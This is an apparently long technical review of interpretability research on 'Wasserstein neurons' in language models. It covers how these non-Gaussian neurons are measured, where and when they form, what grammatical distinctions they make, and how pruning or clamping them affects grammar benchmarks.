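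The second factor depends only on the inputs and is the same for every neuron in the layer, so shuffled MD ranks the neurons only by their gap ratios. The correlation between WD and shuffled MD across a layer would show how much agreement to expect from shape alone, and one could compare it with the correlation between WD and the real MD.

The earlier examples show how the check would work:

| Neuron | WD | Actual MD | Shuffled MD |
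|---|---|---|---|
| w, which separates the close pair | Same as v | 4.35 | 3.12 |
| v, which separates the distant pairs | Same as w | 0.67 | 3.12 |
| Neuron with two distant groups of inputs | 0.68 | 6.0 | 9.5 |

Shuffling lowers the MD of w because w's outputs differ most for the closest pair of inputs, which is usually not true when outputs are assigned to inputs at random. It raises the MD of v, which gives the closest pair identical outputs. It also raises the MD of the neuron with two distant groups, which shows that this neuron's high score came from the distribution of its outputs and not from a tendency to separate close inputs.

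Real Wasserstein neurons won't necessarily all behave like w. Linearity limits how far apart a neuron can send two nearly identical inputs, but shuffling can give them any two outputs on the list. Shuffling might therefore raise MD for most neurons, including some that are unusually good at separating similar inputs. Comparing neurons in the same layer is more useful. If Wasserstein neurons specialise in separating similar inputs, their actual MD should be higher, relative to their shuffled MD, than an ordinary neuron's.

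### Comparing only close inputs

Another option is to compare each input only with its nearest neighbour in the sample, and to divide the difference between their outputs by the neuron's median output difference over all pairs. Most neurons should score well below 1, because neighbouring inputs usually get similar outputs. A neuron that separates similar inputs should score higher than the others in its layer.

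Comparing each input with its nearest neighbour matches the definition of the property more closely than averaging over random pairs. If each input is close to one in every 1,000 others, a sample of 1,000 random pairs will contain about one close pair, so the average will mostly describe how the neuron treats dissimilar inputs. Finding every nearest neighbour in a sample of 10,000 inputs takes about 50 million distance calculations, but the search is only needed once per layer because all neurons in a layer share the same inputs.

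The main difficulty is choosing which neighbours to count. The nearest neighbour of "the" may well be another "the" in a similar sentence. A neuron that separates "for" from "the" could give both occurrences of "the" the same output and so score low. Researchers could count only pairs of different words, or count all pairs below a certain distance and vary the cut-off to see how the result changes. Dividing by the median also brings back some dependence on the shape of the outputs, so it would help to run the shuffling check on these pairs too. Neither paper reports a comparison restricted to nearest neighbours.

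### Comparing layers

N_x also complicates comparisons between layers because it depends on a single pair of inputs. If a sample contains one unusual token whose distance from some other input is twice the largest distance between ordinary inputs, N_x doubles. The MD of every neuron in that layer also roughly doubles, although the neurons are unchanged and almost none of the pairs contain the unusual token. The order of the neurons within the layer stays nearly the same, but one layer may have a higher average MD than another only because its sample had a more extreme outlier.

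Normalisation limits the effect of an unusual token for up and gate projections. In Pythia 1.4B, before LayerNorm's learned scale, no two vectors can be more than about 1.4 times as far apart as two vectors at right angles. The learned scale can stretch some distances further. The inputs to a down projection don't go through this normalisation, so an unusual token could have a much larger effect.

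Random sampling also adds some uncertainty, because a rare outlier may appear in one sample and not in the next. Dividing the input distances by their median instead of their maximum would largely solve both problems without changing the ranking by MD within a layer. Kong and colleagues avoid most of the difficulty by selecting the top neurons within each layer, where the size of N_x doesn't matter.

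## In which layers do these neurons occur, and when do they form in training?

Wasserstein neurons occur from the first feed-forward block of a model to the last. In Pythia 1.4B, they separate from the other neurons within the first sixth of training. The evidence about layers comes mainly from Llama models, while the evidence about training comes from the second feed-forward block of Pythia models.

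### Which matrices contain them

Sawmya and colleagues calculated the WD of every neuron in the feed-forward blocks of Llama-2-7B. The model has 32 blocks, each with 11,008 neurons in both the gate and up projections and 4,096 in the down projection. They found high-WD neurons in every gate and up projection, but in only a few down projections.

Their box plots mark a neuron as an outlier if its WD exceeds the matrix's upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles. This threshold is fairly low. If the WD values in a gate projection were normally distributed, about 38 of the 11,008 neurons would exceed it by chance. The plots are more useful for comparing layers, because they show WD itself rather than a neuron's rank within its layer.

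Some down projections might contain high-WD neurons because of massive activations, which are very large entries in the vectors of a few tokens. Each row of a down projection computes one entry of the vector that the block adds to the residual stream, so a row that writes a massive activation would have a few extreme outputs and could have a high WD. If so, these neurons would have a high WD for a different reason from most high-WD neurons in the gate projections. Measuring their kurtosis would be a simple test.

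In Llama-style models, Kong and colleagues' findings about grammar apply only to gate projections. High-WD neurons in the up projections, whose outputs are multiplied by those of the gate, may do something else.

### Comparing one layer with another

Most experiments select the top 1 per cent of neurons by WD within each layer, so every layer of Llama 3.1 8B contributes 143, even if none of its neurons is strikingly non-Gaussian. Finding where Wasserstein neurons are concentrated would require ranking all the model's neurons together, or counting those above a fixed WD in each layer.

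The same caution applies to Sawmya and colleagues' pruning experiments, in which they select the top 3 per cent of neurons by WD in every feed-forward matrix. Many of the neurons they select in the down projections may not have a high WD compared with neurons in the other matrices.

Kong and colleagues found that disturbing the Wasserstein neurons in early layers harms grammar more than disturbing the same share in later layers, and that pairs of inputs that both get negative outputs are most common in early layers. Since each layer contributes the same share of neurons, these differences must come from what the neurons do or how much the rest of the model depends on them, not from early layers having more of them.

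The overlap between WD and the simpler measures of shape also varies with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 143 neurons by WD include the following numbers of the top 143 by skewness and by kurtosis:

| Layer | Shared with top 143 by skewness | Shared with top 143 by kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 22 |
| 2 to 30 | 80 to 99 | 36 to 63 |
| 31 | 70 | 28 |
| 32 | 56 | 24 |

The overlap is lowest in the first layer and the last two. The Wasserstein neurons there might have outputs that fall into several clusters of similar size, which would give a high WD without much skewness or kurtosis. Alternatively, these layers might have many other neurons that respond strongly to a few rare tokens, and those would rank highest in skewness and kurtosis. Plots of individual neurons from these layers would help show which explanation is right.

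But nearly all the published plots of individual neurons come from the second block. Sawmya and colleagues show the 30 highest-WD neurons in the second up projection of Pythia 1.4B. Neuron 5176 and the six other neurons that Kong and colleagues examine in detail are from the same matrix. The main exception is a set of 30 neurons from the sixteenth block of Llama-2-7B, halfway through the model. Their plots show that irregular output distributions also occur in the middle layers, but not which inputs the neurons separate.

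### Larger models

Kong and colleagues compared the second up projection across the Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger models generally had a higher maximum and average WD. *Input differentiation via negative computation*, an earlier workshop version of the work by Kong, Ning and Shavit, describes Wasserstein neurons as more prevalent in larger models. This must mean that more neurons have a high WD in absolute terms, since the top 1 per cent is the same share in every model.

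Part of the rise in the highest WD may only reflect the number of neurons in the matrix, which is 2,048 in the smallest model and 20,480 in the largest. The maximum of a larger group tends to be higher even when the distribution is the same. Having more neurons wouldn't raise the average, though, so it can't be the whole explanation.

The second block is also at a different relative depth in each model. Pythia 70M has 6 layers and Pythia 12B has 36, so the second block is a third of the way through the smallest model and an eighteenth of the way through the largest. If WD tends to be higher near the start of a model, comparing second blocks would make larger models look more entangled than they are. Averaging WD over all the layers of each model would avoid this.

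### Models with ReLU

The activation function seems to affect where a Wasserstein neuron's output distribution departs from a Gaussian. Kong and colleagues compared neurons from the second up projections of OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU, and Pythia 1.4B, which uses GELU. In OPT, most outputs formed a roughly Gaussian peak below zero, and the irregular part was a tail of positive values with slight lumps. In Pythia, the main peak was close to zero, and the clearest lumps were among the negative values.

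This is what one would expect from the two functions. ReLU erases any difference between two negative pre-activations. Its slope is also zero there, so training would not adjust the neuron's weights in response to such inputs. GELU keeps part of the difference, and its nonzero slope lets training adjust the weights for these inputs.

However, OPT and Pythia differ in more than their activation functions. Their developers trained them on different text, and OPT runs its attention and feed-forward blocks one after the other instead of side by side. By the second feed-forward block, OPT's input vectors have taken in information from other tokens twice, and Pythia's only once. A neuron's bias also matters because it determines which part of the distribution lies below zero, even though standardising the outputs removes its effect on WD. The comparison fits the idea that models use negative values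 when the activation function preserves them, but it can't rule out other causes. A stronger test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with ReLU and one with GELU.

### When they form

At the start of training, a neuron's weights are random and its outputs are close to Gaussian, because the dot products of high-dimensional vectors with a random vector are usually roughly Gaussian if the vectors have similar lengths and no small set of directions dominates. A strongly non-Gaussian neuron therefore has weights that point in an unusual direction for its data, and those weights must have developed during training.

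Sawmya and colleagues tracked when these neurons form in the second up projection of Pythia 1.4B, using 17 copies of the model saved during training. They took the 3 per cent of neurons with the highest WD at the end of training and calculated their WD in each earlier copy. They did the same for the 3 per cent with the lowest WD and for the average of all neurons. All three started with a low WD. By step 5,000, or about 10 billion tokens, the neurons that would become Wasserstein neurons had already separated from the rest, and their WD then levelled off.

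Kong and colleagues followed the top 1 per cent and give a later figure. They report that WD rises sharply during the first 25,000 steps, or about 50 billion tokens, after which the highest-WD neurons are clearly distinguishable. Pythia trains for 143,000 steps, so the two figures correspond to about 3 and 17 per cent of training.

The figures are compatible because each is only an upper limit on when the neurons formed. The later figure may also mark the end of the rise rather than its beginning. Sawmya and colleagues' first measurement after the random starting point was at step 5,000, so the separation could have happened at any time before that. The Pythia release includes a copy of the model from every 1,000 steps and several from before step 1,000, which would allow a much more precise estimate.

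Choosing neurons by their final WD misses any neuron that had a high WD for a while and then lost it, so this method can't show how many neurons were part of the early separation but not the final group. It also makes a rise somewhat more likely to appear, because a group chosen for its extreme values at one time will usually be less extreme at others. The main finding still holds, because all the neurons began close to Gaussian, so the increase is real, and the long plateau shows that the group kept its high WD for most of training.

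Grammatical ability develops over the same period. Kong and colleagues compared the average WD of their group of neurons with the model's accuracy on Targeted Syntactic Evaluation (TSE), which tests whether the model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The two were strongly correlated across the saved copies. But any two things that improve quickly at the start of training will be correlated. Kong and colleagues accept that the correlation might only reflect general improvement, so they also disturbed the neurons directly.

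### How their weights change

The two papers seem to disagree about whether Wasserstein neurons learn differently from others. Sawmya and colleagues measured how far each neuron's weights had moved from their starting values, divided by the length of the starting vector, and found that Wasserstein neurons changed no more than average. Kong and colleagues compared the direction of each neuron's weights at successive points 10,000 steps apart. The weights of Wasserstein neurons changed direction more than average early in training and then stabilized sooner.

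Both findings can be true, because distance depends on a vector's length as well as its direction. Suppose two neurons start with the same weight vector, of length 1. One turns by 60 degrees and keeps its length, while the other turns by 30 degrees and grows to a length of 1.73. Both end up a distance of 1 from where they started, although the first has turned twice as far.

A vector's distance from its random starting point also becomes less informative as training goes on. In thousands of dimensions, a vector that has lost most of its resemblance to its starting point is nearly at right angles to it. Turning further then hardly changes the distance, and most of the remaining change comes from changes in the vector's length.

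The explanation would work if the weight vectors of Wasserstein neurons changed more in direction but grew less in length than those of other neurons. Sawmya and colleagues' data give this some support. They found almost no overlap between the neurons with the highest WD and those with the largest weights, and an apparent slight negative correlation between WD and average weight size across the whole matrix. But neither paper separates the change in length from the change in direction, so the explanation remains a guess. In any case, the unusual outputs of Wasserstein neurons don't come from an unusually large total change in their weights.

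### Other kinds of neuron

Wasserstein neurons are one of several groups of neurons that researchers have identified in language models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that respond to the same text in models trained from different random starting points. They correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in four others, and counted a neuron as universal if its best matches exceeded a random baseline by more than 0.5. About 1.2 per cent of neurons met this threshold in GPT-2 Medium, 1.3 per cent in Pythia 160M and 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 Small.

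Universal neurons are also non-Gaussian. Their pre-activations are usually negative and occasionally very positive, which gives them high skewness and kurtosis, while other neurons are close to Gaussian on both measures. Some universal neurons probably have a high WD as well, although neither Sawmya and colleagues nor Kong and colleagues report how many. The overlap is probably only partial, because the Pythia neurons that Kong and colleagues plot have lumps on the negative side, whereas a typical universal neuron has its extreme values on the positive side.

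The types of universal neuron vary with depth. In GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons for particular words or parts of words were mostly in the first two layers, and neurons that respond to the previous token were most common in layers 4 to 6, counting from zero. Neurons that raise the probability of a set of related tokens became more common after the halfway point, but neurons that lower it outnumbered them in the final layers. Neurons for grammatical features such as plurals and verb forms weren't concentrated in any part of the model. Kong and colleagues found that early layers matter most for grammar, which is compatible with this result because a model can have grammatical neurons throughout and still depend more on the early ones.

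Entropy neurons are found near the end of a model. They make its predictions more or less confident while barely changing which token it ranks first. Gurnee and colleagues describe one in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium and one with the opposite effect in the layer before. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several other models, along with token frequency neurons, which move predictions towards or away from each token's overall frequency. They searched only the final layer, where a neuron's output goes straight to the last normalisation step and the prediction, so their results don't show whether similar neurons occur earlier.

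| Group | How researchers identify it | Weights | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein neurons | Least Gaussian pre-activations in a layer | Slightly smaller than average | Every gate and up projection of Llama-2-7B |
| Universal neurons | Activations match those in separately trained models | Usually large | Different types at different depths |
| Entropy neurons | Large output weights with little direct effect on token scores | Large | Last layers |
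| Token frequency neurons | Effect on predictions depends on how common each token is | Not part of the definition | Final layer, the only one searched |

The weights in the table aren't fully comparable. Gurnee and colleagues' figure for universal neurons combines a neuron's input weights with its output weights (its column of W_down), while Sawmya and colleagues' figure covers only the input weights (its row of W_up). A Wasserstein neuron with modest input weights could still have large output weights.

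Universal neurons also seem to form fairly early, though researchers have not looked at the very start of training. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) examined five GPT-2 Small models a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74 per cent to 5.56 and then 5.71 per cent. More than 80 per cent of universal neurons were still universal at the next point, and in the last two layers more than 90 per cent were. The first measurement came later in training than either estimate of when Wasserstein neurons form, so it can't show which group forms first.

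Gurnee and colleagues' method could also show whether separately trained models develop matching Wasserstein neurons. If they do, the training data probably favour certain distinctions between similar inputs. If they don't, each model's set may be fixed early in training and depend on its random starting weights.

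## What differences between inputs do these neurons pick out?

The best-documented differences are grammatical. Kong and colleagues looked at which tokens individual Wasserstein neurons separate most strongly. One neuron separates prepositions from words like "the", another separates punctuation from other tokens, and a third separates "and" from many other words. Often both tokens in a pair have negative pre-activations that differ only in magnitude. The neurons Kong and colleagues describe individually all come from the second up projection of Pythia 1.4B, so they may not be typical of other layers or models.

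### Ranking pairs of inputs

To find out what a neuron separates, Kong and colleagues sampled 2,000 tokens from the WikiText-2 validation set and formed 1,000 pairs. They ranked the pairs by output distance divided by input distance, the ratio that MD averages, and read the tokens in the highest-ranked pairs. They labelled each token with its part of speech and its role in the sentence using spaCy, an open-source library for analysing text.

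Pairs rank higher when their difference lines up with the neuron's weights. If those weights point roughly from article vectors towards preposition vectors, article-preposition pairs should rank near the top.

However, even a neuron with random weights has ten highest-ranked pairs. Function words (mainly grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "and") and punctuation make up roughly half of ordinary English text, so by chance they would fill about half the places in any ten pairs. A more specific pattern is more convincing, such as the same two kinds of token repeatedly appearing on opposite sides of a pair.

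The sample is also small for finding distinctions between particular words. The 2,000 tokens could form about 2 million pairs, of which the method uses 1,000. If "for" makes up 1 per cent of the text and "the" 6 per cent, only about one in 1,000 random pairs will match "for" with "the". The list might therefore not show that a neuron separates the two words, even if it does so perfectly.

A more direct check would be to compare the neuron's outputs for every "for" and every "the" in the text. This would also show how consistently the neuron separates the two words. A single pair contains only one occurrence of each, and the neuron's outputs might partly depend on the surrounding sentences.

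### Neuron 5176

The most detailed example is neuron 5176. Its ten highest-ranked pairs all have fairly similar input vectors and consist mostly of function words, such as "for" paired with "the".

"For" and "the" are both short, common words, but different words tend to follow them. For example, "the" often follows "for" but almost never follows another "the". Separating them therefore helps a model predict the next token, even if their vectors are similar in most other respects.

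In eight of the ten pairs, the neuron gives both tokens negative outputs, but of quite different sizes. Kong and colleagues call this negative differentiation. A simple detector would give one token a positive output and the other a negative one.

### What the activation function keeps

ReLU would erase the difference between two negative pre-activations, but GELU keeps part of it. For example, GELU turns −0.5 into about −0.154 and −3 into about −0.004, so a difference of about 0.15 remains. The token with the more negative pre-activation now has the higher value.

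How much of a difference survives depends on where the two pre-activations lie, as a few worked cases show:

| Two pre-activations | Difference before | After ReLU | After GELU | After SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and −3 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| −0.5 and −1.05 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| −3 and −5 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| −0.5 and 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.11 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 and 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.65 | 2.55 |

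GELU keeps only 6 per cent of the gap between −0.5 and −3. It keeps almost nothing of the gap between −0.5 and −1.05, because those values lie on either side of its minimum and give about the same output. It also loses the gap between −3 and −5, since it turns both into nearly zero. A pair of tokens can therefore rank high even when the rest of the model receives nearly the same value for both. Ranking the pairs by the difference after GELU would pick out those that stay separated.

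Even the differences that survive are small. The neuron would affect the residual stream about 14 times as much by separating two tokens at −0.5 and 2 as by separating them at −0.5 and −3. Large weights in the neuron's column of W_down could make up for this, as could many neurons separating the same tokens. Finding out whether the model relies on such small values requires experiments that remove them, which Kong and colleagues ran using tests of grammar.

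Research on image classifiers gives some reason for doubt. In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered the signs and magnitudes of neurons' outputs separately. Flipping 20 per cent of the signs reduced accuracy to about chance. When they replaced every magnitude with a random number but kept the original signs, a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, still classified 93 to 95 per cent of images correctly. Two negative outputs have the same sign, so negative differentiation depends entirely on magnitude.

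However, the evidence from image classifiers may not carry over to language models. The classifiers only had to sort images into ten classes, which probably needs fewer fine distinctions than choosing the next word. Göring and colleagues also forced every layer to keep its original signs, so the random magnitudes couldn't cause sign errors in later layers. Simpler feed-forward networks did rely on the magnitudes to some extent, losing 32 to 36 percentage points of accuracy with ReLU, GELU or SiLU when these were randomized.

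### Other neurons in the same matrix

Kong and colleagues applied the pair method to six more neurons from the second up projection of Pythia 1.4B:

| Neuron | What it separates |
|---|---|
| 1168 | "and" from a variety of other tokens |
| 4093 | Past-tense verb forms |
| 4457 | Adpositions (mostly prepositions, such as "in" and "of") from determiners (such as "the" and "this") |
| 4606 | Punctuation from other tokens |
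| 5776 | Numbers from other tokens |
| 6984 | Determiners |

Neurons 1168, 4606 and 5776 each set one kind of token apart from the rest. Neuron 1168 seems very similar to the single-word neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in the first two layers of GPT-2 Medium. If a neuron gives "and" an output far from every other word's, it will also separate "and" from the words whose vectors are closest to it. So separating similar inputs might be a side effect of detecting "and".

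Neuron 4457 is different because its top pairs contrast two particular kinds of token, adpositions and determiners. It separates these two groups, but we can't infer from that what it does with nouns or verbs. Their outputs might fall between the two groups or overlap with one of them.

It is unclear how many neurons have such clear patterns. The top 1 per cent of the matrix by WD is about 82 neurons, and Kong and colleagues present these six as examples of interpretable ones. They suggest that many Wasserstein neurons make fairly coherent grammatical distinctions, but they don't report how many they examined or how many had no clear pattern. They also didn't build an automated system for assigning a grammatical feature to each neuron, which would have let them test the whole matrix.

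### Counting parts of speech

Ten pairs are few enough for a person to see a pattern that isn't there, so Kong and colleagues also counted parts of speech in each neuron's top 50 pairs, which contain 100 tokens. They compared the results with WikiText-2 as a whole:

relative enrichment = (share of the tokens in the top 50 pairs / share of all tokens in WikiText-2) − 1

A value of 0 means a part of speech is as common in the top pairs as in ordinary text, and −1 means it is absent from the top pairs. For example, if determiners made up 10 per cent of the text and 40 of the 100 tokens, their enrichment would be 40/10 − 1 = 3.

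Determiners, adpositions, punctuation, numbers and verbs were all heavily enriched. This fits the patterns in the top ten pairs and makes it less likely that those patterns come from reading too much into a few examples. Function words are common anyway, but the formula corrects for this by dividing by how common they are.

The size of the enrichment is harder to interpret, because rare parts of speech can reach much higher values. Suppose a neuron separates one part of speech from the rest so well that each of the top 50 pairs contains exactly one token of that kind. That part of speech then makes up half of the 100 tokens. Its enrichment is 24 if it makes up 2 per cent of ordinary text, but only 4 if it makes up 10 per cent. A neuron that picks out numbers could therefore look far more specialised than one that picks out determiners equally well.

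Enrichment also doesn't measure which tokens are paired with each other. If determiners and adpositions are both common in the top 50, the neuron may be separating determiners from adpositions, or separating determiners from other determiners and adpositions from other adpositions. Counting how often each combination of categories occurs among the pairs would show which. For neuron 4457, the top ten pairs suggest it separates determiners from adpositions.

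The count also lacks a comparison with ordinary neurons, which is a more serious gap. Some kinds of token might be common in the top pairs of almost any neuron in the layer, for instance if their vectors differ from those of other tokens in a direction that many neurons' weights share. Running the same count on randomly chosen neurons would show how much of the enrichment is specific to Wasserstein neurons.

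### How often both outputs are negative

Neuron 5176 separates most of its top pairs with two negative values. To find out how common this was, Kong and colleagues took the 5 per cent of neurons with the highest MD in each of the 24 layers of Pythia 1.4B, or about 410 neurons per layer, and the top 100 of 1,000 pairs for each neuron. They then sorted the pairs by whether the two outputs were both negative, were both positive, or had opposite signs.

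Pairs with two negative outputs made up at least 30 per cent of the top pairs in every layer except the first, and were most common in layer 2. Pairs with two positive outputs were comparatively rare in every layer. Neuron 5176 is in layer 2, so an example from another layer would probably show less negative differentiation.

To judge whether 30 per cent is a lot, we can compare it with the share expected from an ordinary neuron. Suppose a neuron's outputs are Gaussian with a mean of zero, and all pairs of inputs are equally far apart. Among all pairs, a quarter have two negative outputs, a quarter have two positive outputs and half have one of each. The top pairs have the most widely separated outputs, which usually have opposite signs. In the top 10 per cent of pairs, 95 per cent have one output of each sign, and only 2.5 per cent have two negative outputs.

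A simple shift in the outputs could account for much of the gap between 2.5 and 30 per cent. If the same Gaussian neuron had a mean one standard deviation below zero, about 27 per cent of its top pairs would have two negative outputs and almost none would have two positive ones. At one and a half standard deviations below zero, the share with two negative outputs would be about 53 per cent. A neuron whose outputs are usually negative could therefore reach 30 per cent without any clusters among its negative outputs.

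By contrast, in the Pythia Wasserstein neurons that Kong and colleagues plot, the main peak is close to zero and the extra lumps are below it, so the negative pairs probably do come from the lumps. For the other several hundred neurons in each layer, it would help to know the share among neurons with ordinary MD and a similar mean, but Kong and colleagues don't report it.

A main peak near zero also makes the sorting somewhat arbitrary. Suppose one token in a pair is in a lump at −3 and the other is in the main peak. If the second token's pre-activation is −0.05, the pair counts as two negatives, but if it is 0.05, the pair counts as one negative and one positive. GELU turns these two values into about −0.024 and 0.026, so the rest of the model receives almost the same input either way. Counting only pairs in which both outputs are clearly below zero would give a better idea of how often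 the neurons rely on different negative values.

### Changes during training

Kong and colleagues also followed the high-MD neurons of layer 2 through training. At the start, very few of the top pairs had two outputs of the same sign, as expected from roughly Gaussian outputs centred near zero. Within the first few saved copies of the model, pairs with two negative outputs became common, while pairs with one output of each sign became less common. Pairs with two positive outputs never increased in the same way.

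Training therefore moved these neurons towards separating tokens below zero rather than above it. This could mean that the neurons developed distinct clusters of negative outputs, that their average output fell, or both. The two changes would look the same in the counts, but plotting the neurons' mean outputs over training would help tell them apart.

### Llama 3.1 8B

Negative differentiation is less common in Llama 3.1 8B. Throughout the model, most top pairs have one positive and one negative output. The early layers still have a higher share of pairs with two negative outputs than the later ones, so negative differentiation is most common near the start of both models.

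The overall shares in the two models aren't directly comparable, because Kong and colleagues used a stricter selection for Llama: the top 0.5 per cent of neurons by MD and the top 50 pairs for each. Taking more extreme pairs tends to increase the share with outputs on opposite sides of zero. For the Gaussian neuron with a mean of zero, going from the top 100 to the top 50 pairs reduces the share with two negative outputs from 2.5 to 1.25 per cent. Using the same selection for both models would show how much of the difference remains.

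The activation functions may also matter. Llama's SiLU keeps only about a third as much of the difference between −0.5 and −3 as GELU does, but more of the difference between −3 and −5. To separate two tokens whose pre-activations are both well below zero, a neuron in Llama would therefore need different pre-activations from a neuron in Pythia, often more widely spaced. The values from the up projection can then enlarge or cancel a small difference, and we can't tell which happens from the signs of the gate's pre-activations alone.

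## How much does the model depend on these neurons, and for what?

Damaging a few per cent of a model's neurons does much more harm if they are Wasserstein neurons than if they are chosen at random. When Sawmya and colleagues removed most of these neurons' weights, the model lost many kinds of abilities, including reasoning and mathematics. When Kong and colleagues removed only the neurons' negative pre-activations, the main damage in two of their three models was to grammar.

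### Pruning 3 per cent of the neurons

Sawmya and colleagues pruned neurons in Llama-3-8B with SparseGPT, a method that sets many weights to zero and adjusts the rest to keep a layer's outputs close to the originals. Engineers normally prune all of a model's neurons to make it cheaper to run, but here SparseGPT removed weights from only 3 per cent of the neurons in every feed-forward matrix. The researchers chose these neurons in five ways: by highest WD, highest mean output, highest output variance or largest average weights, or at random.

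Pruning the neurons with the highest WD raised perplexity on WikiText-2 more than pruning those with the largest or most variable outputs, and the difference became clearer as SparseGPT removed more weights. This suggests that Wasserstein neurons matter for more than the size or variability of their outputs.

The researchers then compared the Wasserstein and random groups on five benchmarks: SQuAD 2.0 for reading comprehension, TriviaQA for factual knowledge, GSM8K for mathematics, and MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard for general reasoning. Pruning the Wasserstein neurons significantly harmed reasoning and mathematics, while pruning random neurons left most abilities intact. Once the Wasserstein neurons had lost 95 per cent or more of their weights, the model's performance collapsed. The scores appear only in charts, so the size of the drops is hard to compare with later results.

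The extra damage may occur because the model depends more on Wasserstein neurons, or because SparseGPT preserves their outputs less well. Sawmya and colleagues give evidence for the second explanation. In Pythia 1.4B, the outputs of Wasserstein neurons became more Gaussian as the neurons lost weights, and the researchers suggest that an irregular distribution is harder to reproduce with few weights. A random neuron might therefore keep most of its function with a tenth of its weights, while a Wasserstein neuron might not. Replacing each neuron's output with its average would remove this difference, because neurons in both groups would lose all of their function.

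### Keeping the same neurons intact

If Wasserstein neurons are so sensitive to pruning, a pruned model might work better when they keep all their weights. Sawmya and colleagues tried this in Llama-2-7B, pruning all the other neurons slightly more to keep the total number of removed weights the same. The table gives the resulting perplexities on WikiText-2, where lower is better.

| Share of weights removed | All neurons pruned equally | Top 3% by WD kept intact | Top 10% by WD kept intact |
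|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.219 | 6.259 | 6.522 |
| 70% | 12.73 | 14.70 | 19.48 |
| 90% | 366.0 | 395.7 | 8,066 |

Protecting the Wasserstein neurons made the model worse at every level of pruning. At 50 per cent pruning, the other neurons had to lose about 51.5 per cent of their weights instead of 50, and this small extra loss outweighed the benefit of protection. The figure of 8,066 isn't informative, because keeping 10 per cent of neurons intact while removing 90 per cent of all weights leaves the other neurons with no weights.

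This doesn't contradict the first experiment, which pruned only 3 per cent of the neurons. When SparseGPT prunes every neuron, the other 97 per cent account for much more of the total damage, so a slight increase in their losses can matter more than sparing a small group. Sawmya and colleagues don't report what happens when a random 3 per cent of neurons stay intact, so we can't tell whether protecting Wasserstein neurons is at least better than protecting others. The researchers went on to develop Sparse Expansion, which gives different groups of inputs their own pruned weights.

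### Clamping negative pre-activations

Kong and colleagues made a much narrower change. They left every weight alone and set only the negative pre-activations of the chosen neurons to zero:

new pre-activation = max(old pre-activation, 0)

In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping the top 1 per cent of neurons by WD affects 143 in each gate projection. SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so clamping changes a neuron's value by only about 0.28 at most before the block multiplies it by the matching value from the up projection.

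Even so, clamping the top 2 per cent of neurons doubled perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Doubling it in Qwen3 8B required clamping the top 5 per cent. Clamping the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

A model that has become worse at predicting text will probably also do worse on a grammar test, whatever caused the damage. Kong and colleagues therefore added a perplexity-matched control. They clamped the neurons with the lowest WD in each layer, adding more until perplexity was as high as with the top 1 per cent clamped. This took about 20 per cent of the neurons in Qwen and 50 per cent in Mistral. For Llama, they report 35 per cent in one place and 40 per cent in another, and used 40 per cent in the benchmark tests. If 35 per cent was the closer match, the control damaged Llama slightly too much.

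### The grammar tests

Kong and colleagues used two tests made of sentence pairs, each with a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one. A typical pair would be "The author laughs" and "The author laugh". The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher total probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs and covers a wide range of grammar. Targeted Syntactic Evaluation, or TSE, has about 350,000 pairs but covers only the rules for subject-verb agreement, reflexives and negative polarity items. Reflexives such as "themselves" must match the noun they refer to. Negative polarity items are words such as "ever" that normally need a negative or similar context, so "No author has ever laughed" is fine, but "The author has ever laughed" isn't.

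| Model | Test | Unchanged model | Top 1% by WD clamped | Perplexity-matched control | Random 1% clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |

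Clamping the Wasserstein neurons left Llama and Mistral with about 15 and 13 per cent of their advantage over chance on TSE, while Qwen kept 82 per cent. The matched control raised Llama's and Mistral's TSE scores, although it damaged their predictions of ordinary text as much as clamping the Wasserstein neurons did. General damage therefore can't explain why these two models' scores fell so far when the Wasserstein neurons were clamped.

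The drops on BLiMP were much smaller, at 3.7 points for Llama and 5.4 for Mistral. This may be partly because BLiMP gives equal weight to 67 sets, so a severe failure on a few of them hardly moves the average. TSE covers far fewer kinds of sentence and gives more weight to those with more pairs. The model that scores near 55 per cent on TSE still gets 77.5 per cent on BLiMP, so the low TSE score doesn't mean it has lost nearly all its grammar.

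### Tests of other abilities

To test whether the damage was specific to grammar, Kong and colleagues ran the same models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks covering science questions, common sense, reading comprehension and truthfulness. The next table compares the average change on these benchmarks (calculated from the published scores) with the changes on the grammar tests, all in percentage points.

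| Model | Neurons clamped | BLiMP | TSE | Eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Top 1% by WD | −3.7 | −29.2 | −3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity-matched control | +0.3 | +1.5 | −10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Top 1% by WD | −5.4 | −30.0 | −1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Perplexity-matched control | −0.5 | +2.6 | −8.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | Top 1% by WD | −1.9 | −6.2 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Perplexity-matched control | −1.2 | −2.4 | −1.7 |

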